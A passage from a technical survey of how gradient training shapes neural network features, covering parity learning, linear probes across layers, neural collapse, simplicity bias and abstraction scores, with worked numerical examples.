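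$$\exp\!\left(O\!\left(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon)\right)\right).$$

This also grows quickly, but for large $m$ the number of fixed features exceeds any polynomial in the training time.

A single gradient step on the hidden layer is enough, and SGD then trains only the output weights. The step moves every hidden weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient. Some units then count how many bits in a particular set have particular values, and the output layer combines these counts to test each block's condition. Such units are rare, so the network has to be enormous. The network is also divided in advance into the same blocks as the task, and the step adds random noise to the units' biases. I read this as strong evidence about what gradient training can do in principle, but weak evidence about what it typically does.

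### Several hidden directions

XOR depends on only two of its $d$ inputs. More generally, in a multi-index model, the label depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs, called hidden directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, studied Gaussian inputs and labels that are polynomials in the hidden directions. They proved that a two-layer network can learn a broad class of these functions when gradient descent trains the hidden layer first and then the output layer. The network needs close to $d$ examples, which is the fewest any method could use, up to lower-order factors.

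Early in training, each step roughly multiplies a unit's weight vector by a matrix that depends on the data. XOR illustrates this, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The matrix entry for coordinates $i$ and $j$ is the average of $y\,x_ix_j$ over all inputs. With $y = -x_1x_2$, the average is −1 for the pair (1, 2) and zero for every other pair, so multiplying by this matrix erases all the irrelevant coordinates. With limited data, the other entries are only close to zero, so it takes repeated multiplication to suppress the irrelevant coordinates. But if the hidden layer is trained for too long, all the units line up with the strongest direction and the network loses the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop at an intermediate point, and find that a constant number of steps is too few when data is this scarce. This doesn't contradict Barzilai's single-step result, which relies on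 a far larger network and a different task.

The most substantial assumption is that the matrix contains a signal for every hidden direction. The activation function must also be roughly quadratic near zero, which ReLU is not.

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, worked out how many examples per input dimension gradient descent needs. In their simplest case, the label is the square of one hidden weighted sum, and the network is a single unit with a smooth activation similar to ReLU. They predict that the unit starts to find the hidden direction at about 6.0 examples per dimension, and simulations agree well. The best known efficient algorithm needs only 0.5, so two methods that both need on the order of $d$ examples, where $d$ is the input dimension, can still differ by a factor of 12.

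The square is hard for gradient descent to learn from because it depends on the size of the weighted sum but not its sign. Montanari and Wang proved that gradient descent cannot find such a direction in a fixed number of steps as $d$ grows. It first learns whatever produces a large gradient, and then slows down. Above the threshold, the loss surface where it slows curves downwards along the hidden direction, so training can make progress again. In one run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value, and only later did the unit align with the hidden direction. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The curvature result is proved, but the claim that curvature determines what happens later in training rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

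### Why parity is hard for gradients

Parity extends XOR to $k$ bits: the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The hand-built layer extends too. If $s$ is the number of 1s among the relevant bits, then

$$\mathrm{relu}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-2) - \dots,$$

with $k$ terms, is 1 for odd $s$ and 0 for even $s$. Anyone who knows which bits are relevant can therefore compute parity with $k$ hidden units and one threshold.

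The bits that determine a parity can be hard to find by gradient descent. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on the parity of a random subset of $d$ bits. The hidden layer had $10d$ ReLU units, more than enough to represent any such parity, but accuracy worsened as $d$ increased. At around $d = 30$, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

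A nearly correct guess about the subset earns no partial credit. If a learner includes one bit too many, its answers are right exactly half the time. The gradient suffers from the same problem. With labels of ±1 and squared loss, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is the average of the label times $g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. There are $2^d$ possible parities and they are all uncorrelated with one another, so the squared correlations of $g$ with all of them add up to the average of $g^2$. A typical parity gets a tiny share of this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' general bound, for a class $\mathcal{H}$ of uncorrelated targets, is

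$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \le \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

where $G^2$ bounds the average squared size of the output's derivatives. For all parities of 30 bits, $|\mathcal{H}|$ is about a billion, so switching to a different parity typically changes the gradient by around $G/32{,}768$. The noise from using a limited batch easily drowns this out, and a wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it increases $G$ enormously. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) gives a related bound for targets that are only almost pairwise independent.

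This obstacle applies to ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights, so it doesn't quite prove that SGD can't learn parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual random inputs, and conjectures that SGD could learn it efficiently from a carefully designed initialisation.

SGD does succeed when only a few bits are relevant. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 network configurations on parities of $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 bits out of $d$ = 10, 20 or 30. For every configuration, at least one learning rate solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. However, the number of steps grew roughly as $d^{\alpha k}$, for a small constant $\alpha$.

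Barak and colleagues explain this with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, using inputs of ±1. For a relevant bit, the gradient measures how strongly a majority vote over all the inputs correlates with the parity of the other $k - 1$ relevant bits. For an irrelevant bit, it measures the weaker correlation with a parity of $k + 1$ bits. The difference is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes around $d^{k-1}$ examples. For XOR this is about $d$, in line with Glasgow's theorem. For $d = 30$, again ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 27,000 examples when $k$ is 4 and about 20 trillion when $k$ is 10.

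In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this was not due to a random search that eventually got lucky. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, and the time to success depended much more on the starting weights than on the order of the examples. The movement of the weights also showed steady progress during the plateau. They also proved that no low-dimensional set of fixed features can fit every such parity with output weights of moderate size, so the successful networks must have learned their features.

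### Stalled training

Several papers from 2026 look at why training on parity gets stuck. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) shows that local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse, need not be the reason. It studies tree tensor networks, which combine the input bits pairwise in a tree, and proves that parity has no bad local minima of the kind considered, so a path that lowers the loss always exists. But with $n$ input bits, every such path from one half-trained state has order at least $n/2$, so the loss is very flat at the start of the path.

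Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compare the width needed to represent a parity with the width needed to discover it. Their measure, effective width, counts how many genuinely different functions the hidden units provide, since many units can be near-copies of each other. They assume that the learner sees each gradient only up to some error and leaves the hidden layer alone if the reported gradient is zero. Below a critical effective width, every useful entry of the gradient can vanish within the error, and the hidden layer stays frozen. Up to logarithmic factors, and for starting weights that aren't negative, the critical effective width $R$ satisfies

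$$N \cdot R \approx d^{\,k-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of fresh examples behind each gradient. A parity of three bits out of 100 needs only about three units once the network has learned it, whereas the product of $N$ and $R$ has to be around 10,000 for the network to discover it.

Extra units can thus make up for imprecise gradients, at least in this model. But Barak and colleagues found that widening real networks eventually stopped reducing training time. This may be because ordinary random units add little effective width, since Singh and colleagues' efficient construction uses specially chosen units that each receive a small pool of inputs. The gradients in real SGD are also noisy rather than exactly zero, so the hidden layer never stops changing entirely.

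Labels for the intermediate steps make parity much easier to learn. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to compute the parity of the slopes in a set of images, each containing a line that sloped up or down. Training on the final answer alone made no progress once there were enough images in each set. When the training data also included the slope in each image as a label, the network learned in far fewer steps.

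Ma (2026), in *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, gave small transformers similar hints by training them to output the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on up to the whole string. Half the runs reached 80% accuracy on whole strings with about 1,100 training examples for 11 input bits, 2,600 for 15, and 9,300 for 19. Runs with very little data fitted every training example but were confidently wrong on new ones, often in different ways. With more data, some runs learned the task and then lost it, starting with the longest parities, and many later recovered. A threshold readout that works at one point can therefore fail later in training, even with the same data and task.

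### Equal accuracy, unequal strength

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a network that has learned both an easy feature and a hard one represents them with unequal strength. They trained a four-layer network on 32 binary inputs to compute two features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The network reached perfect accuracy on new inputs for both.

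A feature's strength was measured as the share of variance in the last hidden layer's activations that its value explains. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. It also gained strength long after the network had mastered it, mostly while the network was learning the hard feature. A plot of the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the parity. A researcher who looked only at this plot could conclude that the network had never learned parity, although a linear readout recovers it perfectly. A linear probe could recover the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network, so training did little to make that feature readable.

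Networks normally learn the easy feature first, so Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can compute parity in several ways, and may represent combinations of the four inputs instead of the final answer, so they also counted the variance explained by all 16 combinations. The gap remained large if the network had learned both features together. It disappeared if the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

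Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Similar biases appeared in image and language networks, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them.

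## Image classifiers, layer by layer

If an image classifier labels its training images correctly, its last hidden layer must be linearly separable, as the last-layer argument showed, but the training loss doesn't require this of earlier layers. Alain and Bengio (2016) tested those layers by fitting a linear probe to each one in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*.

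One of their networks was ResNet-50, trained to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. It processes an image in 16 blocks. Each block outputs a set of channels, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image some pattern appears. Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the whole image, fitted a probe to the averages, and measured its error on images that the probe had not seen:

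| Position | Channels | Probe error (%), block by block |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 94, 89, 88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 87, 82, 79, 76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 77, 69, 67, 62, 57, 51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 41, 39, 31 |

Random guessing would give an error of 99.9%. The probe's error fell at 15 of the 16 steps and rose by one point at the other. Later blocks also give the probe more channels, which could explain some of the improvement, but not the drop from 77% to 51% over blocks 8 to 13, where the number of channels stays the same. The error measured on the input is less informative, because averaging a colour image leaves only three numbers.

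As with BERT's vectors, the improvement comes entirely from rearranging information that is already there. Alain and Bengio describe the rise in separability as a by-product of a loss that acts directly only on the last layer.

Random layers can do some of this too. In a small untrained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the probe's test error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, and most of the gain came from the first ReLU. SGD therefore contributes little on MNIST, but it contributes much more on ImageNet. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon, 2019) lists 12.9% accuracy for a random convolutional network, while the probe on ResNet-50's last block reached 69%. The architectures differ, so the 12.9% is only a rough baseline.

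SGD doesn't improve every layer either. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer MNIST network and added a connection that carried the input past the first half of the layers. The network then trained normally, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers.

### Separability during training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, followed the layers over 100 passes through the training data. The task was to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Given a direction $w$, their measure takes every pair of one aeroplane $a$ and one car $b$ and computes

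$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{\left|\sum w \cdot (a - b)\right|}{\sum \left|w \cdot (a - b)\right|}.$$

If four pairs give differences of 3, 2, 1 and −1, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The score is 1 if all the differences have the same sign, meaning a cutoff along $w$ separates the classes.

In eight kinds of network, including a vision transformer, the score rose as training accuracy rose, and it was higher in layers closer to the output. When the score fluctuated, accuracy tended to fluctuate too.

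Zhang and colleagues computed these curves on 2,000 images for the small networks and 500 for the large ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so by Cover's count a threshold on the raw pixels can reproduce any labelling of so few images, unless they happen to be linearly dependent. The best possible $w$ would therefore score 1 before the first layer. The curves vary because, to save computing time, they used the direction from one class's average to the other's instead of the best one. The curves rise during training because this particular direction separates the classes better, which is more interesting than the fact that some direction can separate them.

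Results from one of the eight networks suggest that the labels drive the rise in separability. Zhang and colleagues first trained a deep belief network layer by layer to model the images without labels, and its layers became less separable than the raw pixels. Once they began training it on the labels with SGD, separability increased quickly.

The improvement within a layer has to come from the activation function. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying by weights and adding biases doesn't change separability, as long as this step doesn't merge different points. The weights matter because they determine where the points lie before activation. Functions like ReLU can also undo a separation, for example by turning two classes of negative numbers into zeros. The paper gives conditions on the points before activation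 that guarantee an improvement afterwards. In all 8,202 test cases where the method could guarantee that no existing separation was lost, the actual gain was at least as large as the guaranteed one.

### The most separable layer isn't the best input

Belilovsky and colleagues trained each layer of a network directly for separability. They trained one convolutional layer with a linear classifier on top, froze the layer, discarded the classifier, and trained the next layer in the same way on the first one's outputs. In other versions, the temporary classifier had one or two hidden layers, so the outputs of the layer being trained only had to be good inputs to a small network.

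On CIFAR-10, the version with linear classifiers reached 88.3% accuracy, and the other two reached 90.4% and 91.7%. On ImageNet, the figures were 58.1%, 65.7% and 69.7%. The comparison slightly favors the larger classifiers, because the last temporary classifier stays in the finished network and makes it deeper.

Linear probes on the trained layers give a fairer comparison. Layers trained for linear separability were ahead at first, but they levelled off and the deeper layers of the other versions overtook them. Training every layer to be as separable as possible therefore produced a less separable representation in the end.

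Parity shows how this can happen. With bits written as ±1, the parity of four bits depends on the product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. Suppose a layer computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$. The label is the XOR of these two numbers, so a threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right, and a linear probe on the layer would perform poorly. Yet two ReLU units in the next layer are enough to make the classes linearly separable. Training a layer only to help a linear classifier does not favor these products over another feature that helps slightly more right away.

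### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a surprisingly regular pattern in how ordinary training divides this work between layers. For each layer they compared the spread of activation vectors within classes to the spread between classes. Let $S_W$ be the covariance matrix of the vectors around their own class means, and $S_B$ the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean. The ratio is

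$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\left(S_W S_B^{+}\right),$$

where $S_B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $S_B$ along the directions in which the class means differ and ignores the rest. He and Su call $D$ the separation fuzziness. For two classes of equal size it is simply the variance within classes along the line joining the means, divided by the square of half the distance between them. If one class has activations 0 and 2 on a single unit and the other has 4 and 6, the variance is 1, half the distance is 2, and $D$ is 0.25.

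The law states that every layer multiplies $D$ by about the same factor $\rho$:

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0.$$

In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, $\rho$ was 0.818. At that rate, a $D$ of 0.25 would fall to 0.205 after one layer, 0.167 after two, and about 0.0055 after nineteen, halving roughly every three and a half layers. He and Su trained nine such networks, with 4, 8 or 20 layers and three variants of gradient descent. The correlation between layer number and the logarithm of $D$ was between −0.997 and −1.000.

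A small $D$ implies that a threshold works well. With two equal classes and a cutoff halfway between their means, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the share of examples on the wrong side is at most $D$. For $D = 0.0055$, this bound is about one example in 180.

He and Su found the same pattern with other datasets and learning rates, and with classes of unequal size. In residual networks like ResNet it holds from block to block, though it is slightly clearer in plain feedforward networks. The pattern does not hold early in training. At random initialisation, $D$ can increase from layer to layer, and at first the early layers improve faster than the later ones. In the 20-layer network the pattern appeared only after about 100 passes through the data.

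The law doesn't guarantee a small $D$ at the last layer. A network with only 20 units per layer did not separate the data well. Adding layers doesn't always help either, because $\rho$ can rise with depth. The best depth was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

$D$ is also a flawed measure of separability, because it can be large even when a linear rule separates the classes perfectly. Suppose one class has activation vectors (−10, −9) and (10, 11), and the other has (−10, −11) and (10, 9). The rule $h_2 - h_1 > 0$ separates them perfectly, but $D$ is 100 because each class is widely spread along the direction between the class means. If the next layer subtracts the first coordinate from the second, $D$ falls to 0, though by Wei and Yang's theorem that step can't change separability. So some of the steady improvement in $D$ may come from rearranging classes that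 were already separable so that the direction between their means separates them. The ResNet-50 probes also improved unevenly, by two points between blocks 2 and 4 and by ten between blocks 13 and 14, so equal improvements in $D$ needn't mean equal improvements in how well a linear rule separates the classes.

### Neural collapse

If training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images, the last hidden layer becomes even more orderly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this neural collapse and described it by four properties, which training approaches gradually:

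1. The activation vectors of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal length, and every pair is at the same angle, as far apart as possible.
3. The output weights $w_k$ for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. For any activation vector, the network picks the class whose mean is nearest.

With three classes, the means $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ sum to zero because they are measured from the overall mean. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $c$, taking the dot product of the sum with $m_1$ gives $1 + 2c = 0$, so $c$ is −0.5. The means are then 120 degrees apart, for example at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). With $C$ classes, the same argument gives a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$.

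The fourth property follows from the second and third. The network scores class $k$ by $m_k \cdot h$, up to a scale and a constant that are the same for every class, and

$$\|h - m_k\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,m_k \cdot h + 1.$$

The first and last terms on the right don't depend on $k$, so the highest score always belongs to the nearest mean. For $h$ = (0.2, 0.6), the scores are 0.20, 0.42 and −0.62, and the squared distances are 1.00, 0.56 and 2.64, so the second class has both the highest score and the nearest mean. If the means had different lengths, the last term would vary by class and the two rules could pick different classes.

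Collapse lets a single threshold separate each class from all the others, which the last-layer argument does not establish. In the three-class example, $m_1 \cdot h$ is 1 for every training image in the first class and −0.5 for all other training images, so any cutoff between these values works.

But collapse also makes every grouping of the classes separable. A threshold can split ten class means spaced like this into two groups in all 511 possible ways. A probe on a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network would therefore separate the training images of animals from those of vehicles without error, and would do just as well if the ten classes were divided at random. Collapse does not produce shared directions either. If red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares were four classes of a collapsed network, the direction from red circles to red squares would be at right angles to the direction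 from blue circles to blue squares, giving a parallelism score of 0. Collapse also gives no reason to expect that a cutoff on a single unit would be enough, because its definition allows the whole arrangement to be rotated.

The evidence for collapse covers seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, and three families of network: VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models with SGD for 300 or 350 passes through the data, trying 10 learning rates on ImageNet and 25 on the other datasets. For each combination of dataset and network, they kept the model with the lowest final test error. Every class had the same number of training images. Across the 21 combinations, the cosines between class means moved towards $-1/(C-1)$ for $C$ classes, and the spread within classes kept shrinking well after training accuracy had passed 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet).

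Papyan and colleagues claim that collapse comes with better performance on new images. Between near-zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations, by a median of 0.35 points. It fell in the other three, including two of the three ImageNet networks; DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 65.04% to 62.38%. Choosing the models by their final test error also favours runs that improved late. In addition, the learning rate dropped tenfold twice during training, which could have raised accuracy by itself.

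### Does gradient training have to reach collapse?

Papyan and colleagues proved that the third and fourth properties follow from the first two if the output layer is optimal for the activations it receives, by either least squares or largest margin. The first two still had to be explained. Most later theory treats the last layer's activation vectors as free variables that the optimiser can set to any values. This makes collapse easier to derive, but leaves out the images and the layers that process them.

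In 2025, Arthur Jacot and co-workers removed this simplification in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*. Their theorem covers networks trained by full gradient descent on squared error with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The network must have a very wide first layer and end in at least two linear layers with no activation function between them.

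The central idea is fairly simple. Call the last two weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, so that the activation vector is $h = W_1 z$ for some earlier vector $z$ and the output is $W_2 h$. Weight decay pushes the two matrices towards balance,

$$W_2^{\top} W_2 \approx W_1 W_1^{\top}.$$

If this holds exactly, $W_1$ can only produce vectors in directions that affect the output of $W_2$. When the training error is zero, all images in a class have the same output. Any difference between their vectors $h$ would make the outputs differ, so the variation within each class is zero.

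This establishes the first property for the training procedure itself. The proof of equal spacing also requires that the features entering the linear layers aren't stretched much more in some directions than in others. Jacot and co-workers show that this holds for solutions that are nearly optimal or that remain stable at large learning rates, but they don't show that gradient descent always reaches such solutions.

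In another 2025 result, Peter Súkeník and co-workers proved that the lowest-loss solutions for deep residual networks and transformers with weight penalties are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves as the network gets deeper. The theorem covers only these solutions, and SGD might stop somewhere else. Both results depend on regularisation, and neither covers SGD on an ordinary ReLU network without it.

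### New images and new tasks

All four properties concern the positions of training images, but a probe needs to work on images the network hasn't seen. Papyan and colleagues' own figures show that collapse doesn't extend to those images. Their ImageNet ResNet classified more than 99% of its training images correctly but only 64.45% of its test images. On test images too, the class it chose was increasingly the one with the nearest mean. So roughly a third of the test images must have landed closer to another class's mean than to their own, which couldn't happen if they had collapsed as well. The researchers Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran examined this directly in 2022 and concluded that collapse occurs on the training set but not on the test set.

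Collapse can also make a layer less useful for tasks other than predicting the original labels. If every truck in the training set had exactly the same activation vector, no readout could distinguish a red truck from a white one. Real networks never collapse completely, but Hui and co-workers found cases where longer training produced last-layer features that transferred worse to a new task. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* that too much separation between classes can cause overfitting, because features that generalise require some entanglement between classes.

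The objection doesn't apply to the layer-by-layer improvement in ResNet-50, because Alain and Bengio measured it on held-out images. A threshold can work well on new data even if the representations of each class don't shrink to a point.

### Simplicity bias

So far, the probes show that SGD makes image categories easier to read, but they don't show what property of the images it uses to do so. Preetum Nakkiran and co-workers investigated the order in which this happens in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019). They compared a network during training with a linear classifier fitted directly to the pixels, on two-class tasks made from MNIST and CIFAR-10 among others. Let $F$ be the network's prediction, $L$ the linear classifier's prediction and $Y$ the true label. Their measure was

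$$I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L),$$

where the first term is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label, and the second is what it still adds once we know the linear classifier's prediction. If the network always agrees with the linear classifier, the second term is zero and the linear classifier explains everything the network has learned.

That was very nearly the case in the first phase of training, when the network's accuracy rose quickly and the linear classifier accounted for almost all of it. Later, the second term grew while the difference stayed roughly constant, so the network kept what it had learned first and added to it. Replacing the linear classifier with small convolutional networks of increasing depth showed a similar progression towards more complex functions.

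This matches experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, in which networks learned an easy feature before a hard one. It also helps explain the long plateaus on parity. A linear rule on the input does barely better than chance there, so the quick first phase is missing.

Lampinen and colleagues' networks needed both features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and co-workers tested what happens when one feature is enough. They made each image by placing an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Images in one class always showed a zero and a car, and images in the other always showed a one and a truck. Either half was therefore enough to identify the class, but the digits are much easier to tell apart than the photographs.

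Shah and co-workers trained several standard architectures to near-perfect accuracy on images that each combined a digit and a photograph. They then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the class. Shuffling the photographs made almost no difference to accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance, even though the photographs still matched the class every time.

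They found the same behaviour in artificial data where they could define simplicity exactly. A single cutoff on one coordinate separated the classes. On the other coordinates, the classes alternated in bands, so a classifier needed several cutoffs. Networks relied only on the first coordinate. They did so even when noise made it less predictive than the banded ones, which lowered their accuracy on new data from the same source. Training several networks and averaging their predictions, or training on deliberately perturbed inputs, often failed to help.

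A linear probe for "truck" on the last layer of such a network would be almost perfect on ordinary test images, but it would be detecting the digit. The held-out conditions in a probing experiment therefore have to separate features that always occurred together in training. Shuffling shows which half of the image the network's answer depends on, but it can't show whether the network has lost information about the other half. Car and truck might still be distinguishable from its earlier layers, which would take a separate probe to test.

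## Shape and colour networks, and directions that hold across contexts

A linear probe for "square" that is fitted on red squares and red circles may fail on blue ones, even if squares are easy to separate from circles in both colours. For example, suppose a layer has two units, with red squares at (1, 1), red circles at (−1, −1), blue squares at (1, −1) and blue circles at (−1, 1). A cutoff of 0 on the first unit separates every square from every circle. But the second unit works equally well among red objects, so a probe fitted only on them may use both units. The obvious probe adds the two, which gives 2 for red squares and −2 for red circles, but 0 for all blue objects, so it can't separate blue squares from blue circles.

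The abstraction score measures how far a direction found in one colour carries over to the other. Let $u_{\text{red}}$ be the average activation vector of red squares minus that of red circles, and let $u_{\text{blue}}$ be the same difference for blue objects. The score is their cosine,

$$\alpha = \frac{u_{\text{red}} \cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|},$$

which the earlier examples called the parallelism score. At 1 the direction is fully shared. At 0, as in the example above, the red probe is no better than guessing on blue shapes, and below 0 it gets more of them wrong than right.

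The word "abstraction" comes from neuroscience. In *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), Marcus Benna and colleagues described a geometry that encodes several abstract variables at once and lets a readout generalise to new examples. They observed it in the prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys, and found something similar in a simulated network trained with backpropagation, the standard method for computing the gradients for SGD.

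To see what lowers the score, let $s$ be 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let $c$ be 1 for red and −1 for blue. We can always write the four average vectors as

$$\mu(s, c) = m + s\,m_S + c\,m_C + sc\,m_{SC}.$$

The product $sc$ is 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for the other two classes, so $m_{SC}$ encodes the XOR of shape and colour. The step from circle to square is $2(m_S + m_{SC})$ for red objects and $2(m_S - m_{SC})$ for blue ones. If $m_S$ and $m_{SC}$ are at right angles, the score becomes

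$$\alpha = \frac{1 - \nu}{1 + \nu}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\|m_{SC}\|^2}{\|m_S\|^2}.$$

So the score depends on how strong the interaction $SC$ is compared with the shape signal $S$. They are equally strong in the example above, so $\nu$ is 1. In the example from the first section, where the steps were (2, 1) and (2, −1), $\nu$ is 0.25 and the score is 0.6.

### An exactly solvable network

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) analyses how this ratio changes during training. The simplest network in the paper has one hidden layer and no activation function, so each layer computes only weighted sums. Training minimises squared error plus a small penalty on the output weights. The inputs and targets are both vectors that depend on shape and colour, with some noise. The ratio is $\nu_x$ for the inputs and $\nu_y$ for the targets. For example, if the network has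 to output the three numbers $s$, $c$ and $0.5\,sc$, then $\nu_y$ is 0.25.

After long training, the score approaches

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

If the interaction is as strong as the shape signal in the inputs ($\nu_x = 1$) and $\nu_y$ is 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and the score is 0.33. If either ratio is zero, the score is 1.

The square root comes from the way each component grows. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of one component in the hidden layer, and let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the same component in the inputs and targets. Then

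$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,a\,b\,\lambda}{(1 + \gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is larger when the penalty is smaller. Once $\lambda$ is large, the output weights already fit that component well, so there is little error left to drive further growth. The equation then makes $\lambda$ grow in proportion to $\sqrt{a\,b\,t}$, and the ratio of interaction to shape settles at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$.

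Extra layers bring the final score closer to that of the targets. With $L$ hidden layers, the result is equivalent to a weighted geometric mean of the two ratios in the last hidden layer:

$$\nu = \nu_x^{1/(L+1)}\;\nu_y^{L/(L+1)}.$$

For $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, four hidden layers give a ratio of 0.33 and a score of 0.50. Within that network, the score rises from 0.14 in the first hidden layer to 0.27, 0.39 and 0.50. But depth helps only if the targets have the smaller ratio. If we swap the two values, one hidden layer still gives 0.33, and four give only 0.14.

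### From scores to probe errors

Yang and colleagues also give an approximate error rate for a probe that takes its direction from red objects and classifies blue ones:

$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the probe's output for blue objects of the same shape. The approximation assumes that these outputs follow a normal distribution. Suppose that the average blue square and the average blue circle are $4\sigma$ apart. For $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.25$, the formula gives:

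| Hidden layers | Final score | Error on blue shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 16% |
| Very many | 0.60 | 12% |

The red probe would have an error of 2.3% if its direction were fully shared. Even in a very deep network, its error is about five times that.

However, this calculation takes only the direction from the red objects. The cutoff is the midpoint between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and finding it normally requires labelled blue examples. In the earlier example of shapes on a line, the abstraction score is 1 and a re-centred probe makes no mistakes, but the cutoff that works for red shapes classifies every blue circle as a square. A high abstraction score is therefore evidence that a direction can be reused, but a threshold rule that also reuses the cutoff can still fail.

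### Small initial weights

While $\lambda$ is small, the growth equation gives exponential growth at a rate proportional to $a\,b$. If $\nu_x\nu_y$ is below 1, the shape signal grows faster than the interaction and becomes much larger. Later the shape signal's growth slows, the interaction catches up, and the score falls towards its final value.

Smaller initial weights give the shape signal more time to get ahead of the interaction. In the one-layer example, if $\gamma\lambda$ starts at 0.01 for both shape and interaction, the score peaks at about 0.90 before it falls to 0.33. If $\gamma\lambda$ starts at one millionth for both, the peak is 0.9999. The time the network spends near a perfect score also grows, in proportion to the logarithm of one over the initial strength. For any fixed training time, small enough initial weights would therefore make a temporary score of nearly 1 look permanent.

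This result is sensitive to the theory's assumption that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. Yang and colleagues compared this simplified version of training with ordinary gradient descent on both layers, starting with output weights of zero. The scores differed most early in training, when the simplified version's score peaked, and became close later. The researchers accept that the approximation does not describe the earliest phase accurately.

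The theory also assumes that the four classes are equally common and that the constant, shape, colour and interaction components are at right angles to one another. It covers two binary concepts and models training as a continuous process on the full dataset rather than on random batches. The results for deeper networks require all layers to strengthen each component equally.

### Activation functions weaken the score

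If a unit's weighted sum is $s + c$, changing a circle to a square raises the sum by 2 in both colours, from 0 to 2 for red and from −2 to 0 for blue. ReLU turns −2 into 0, so the increase after ReLU is still 2 for red but 0 for blue. The unit now detects red squares rather than shape in general.

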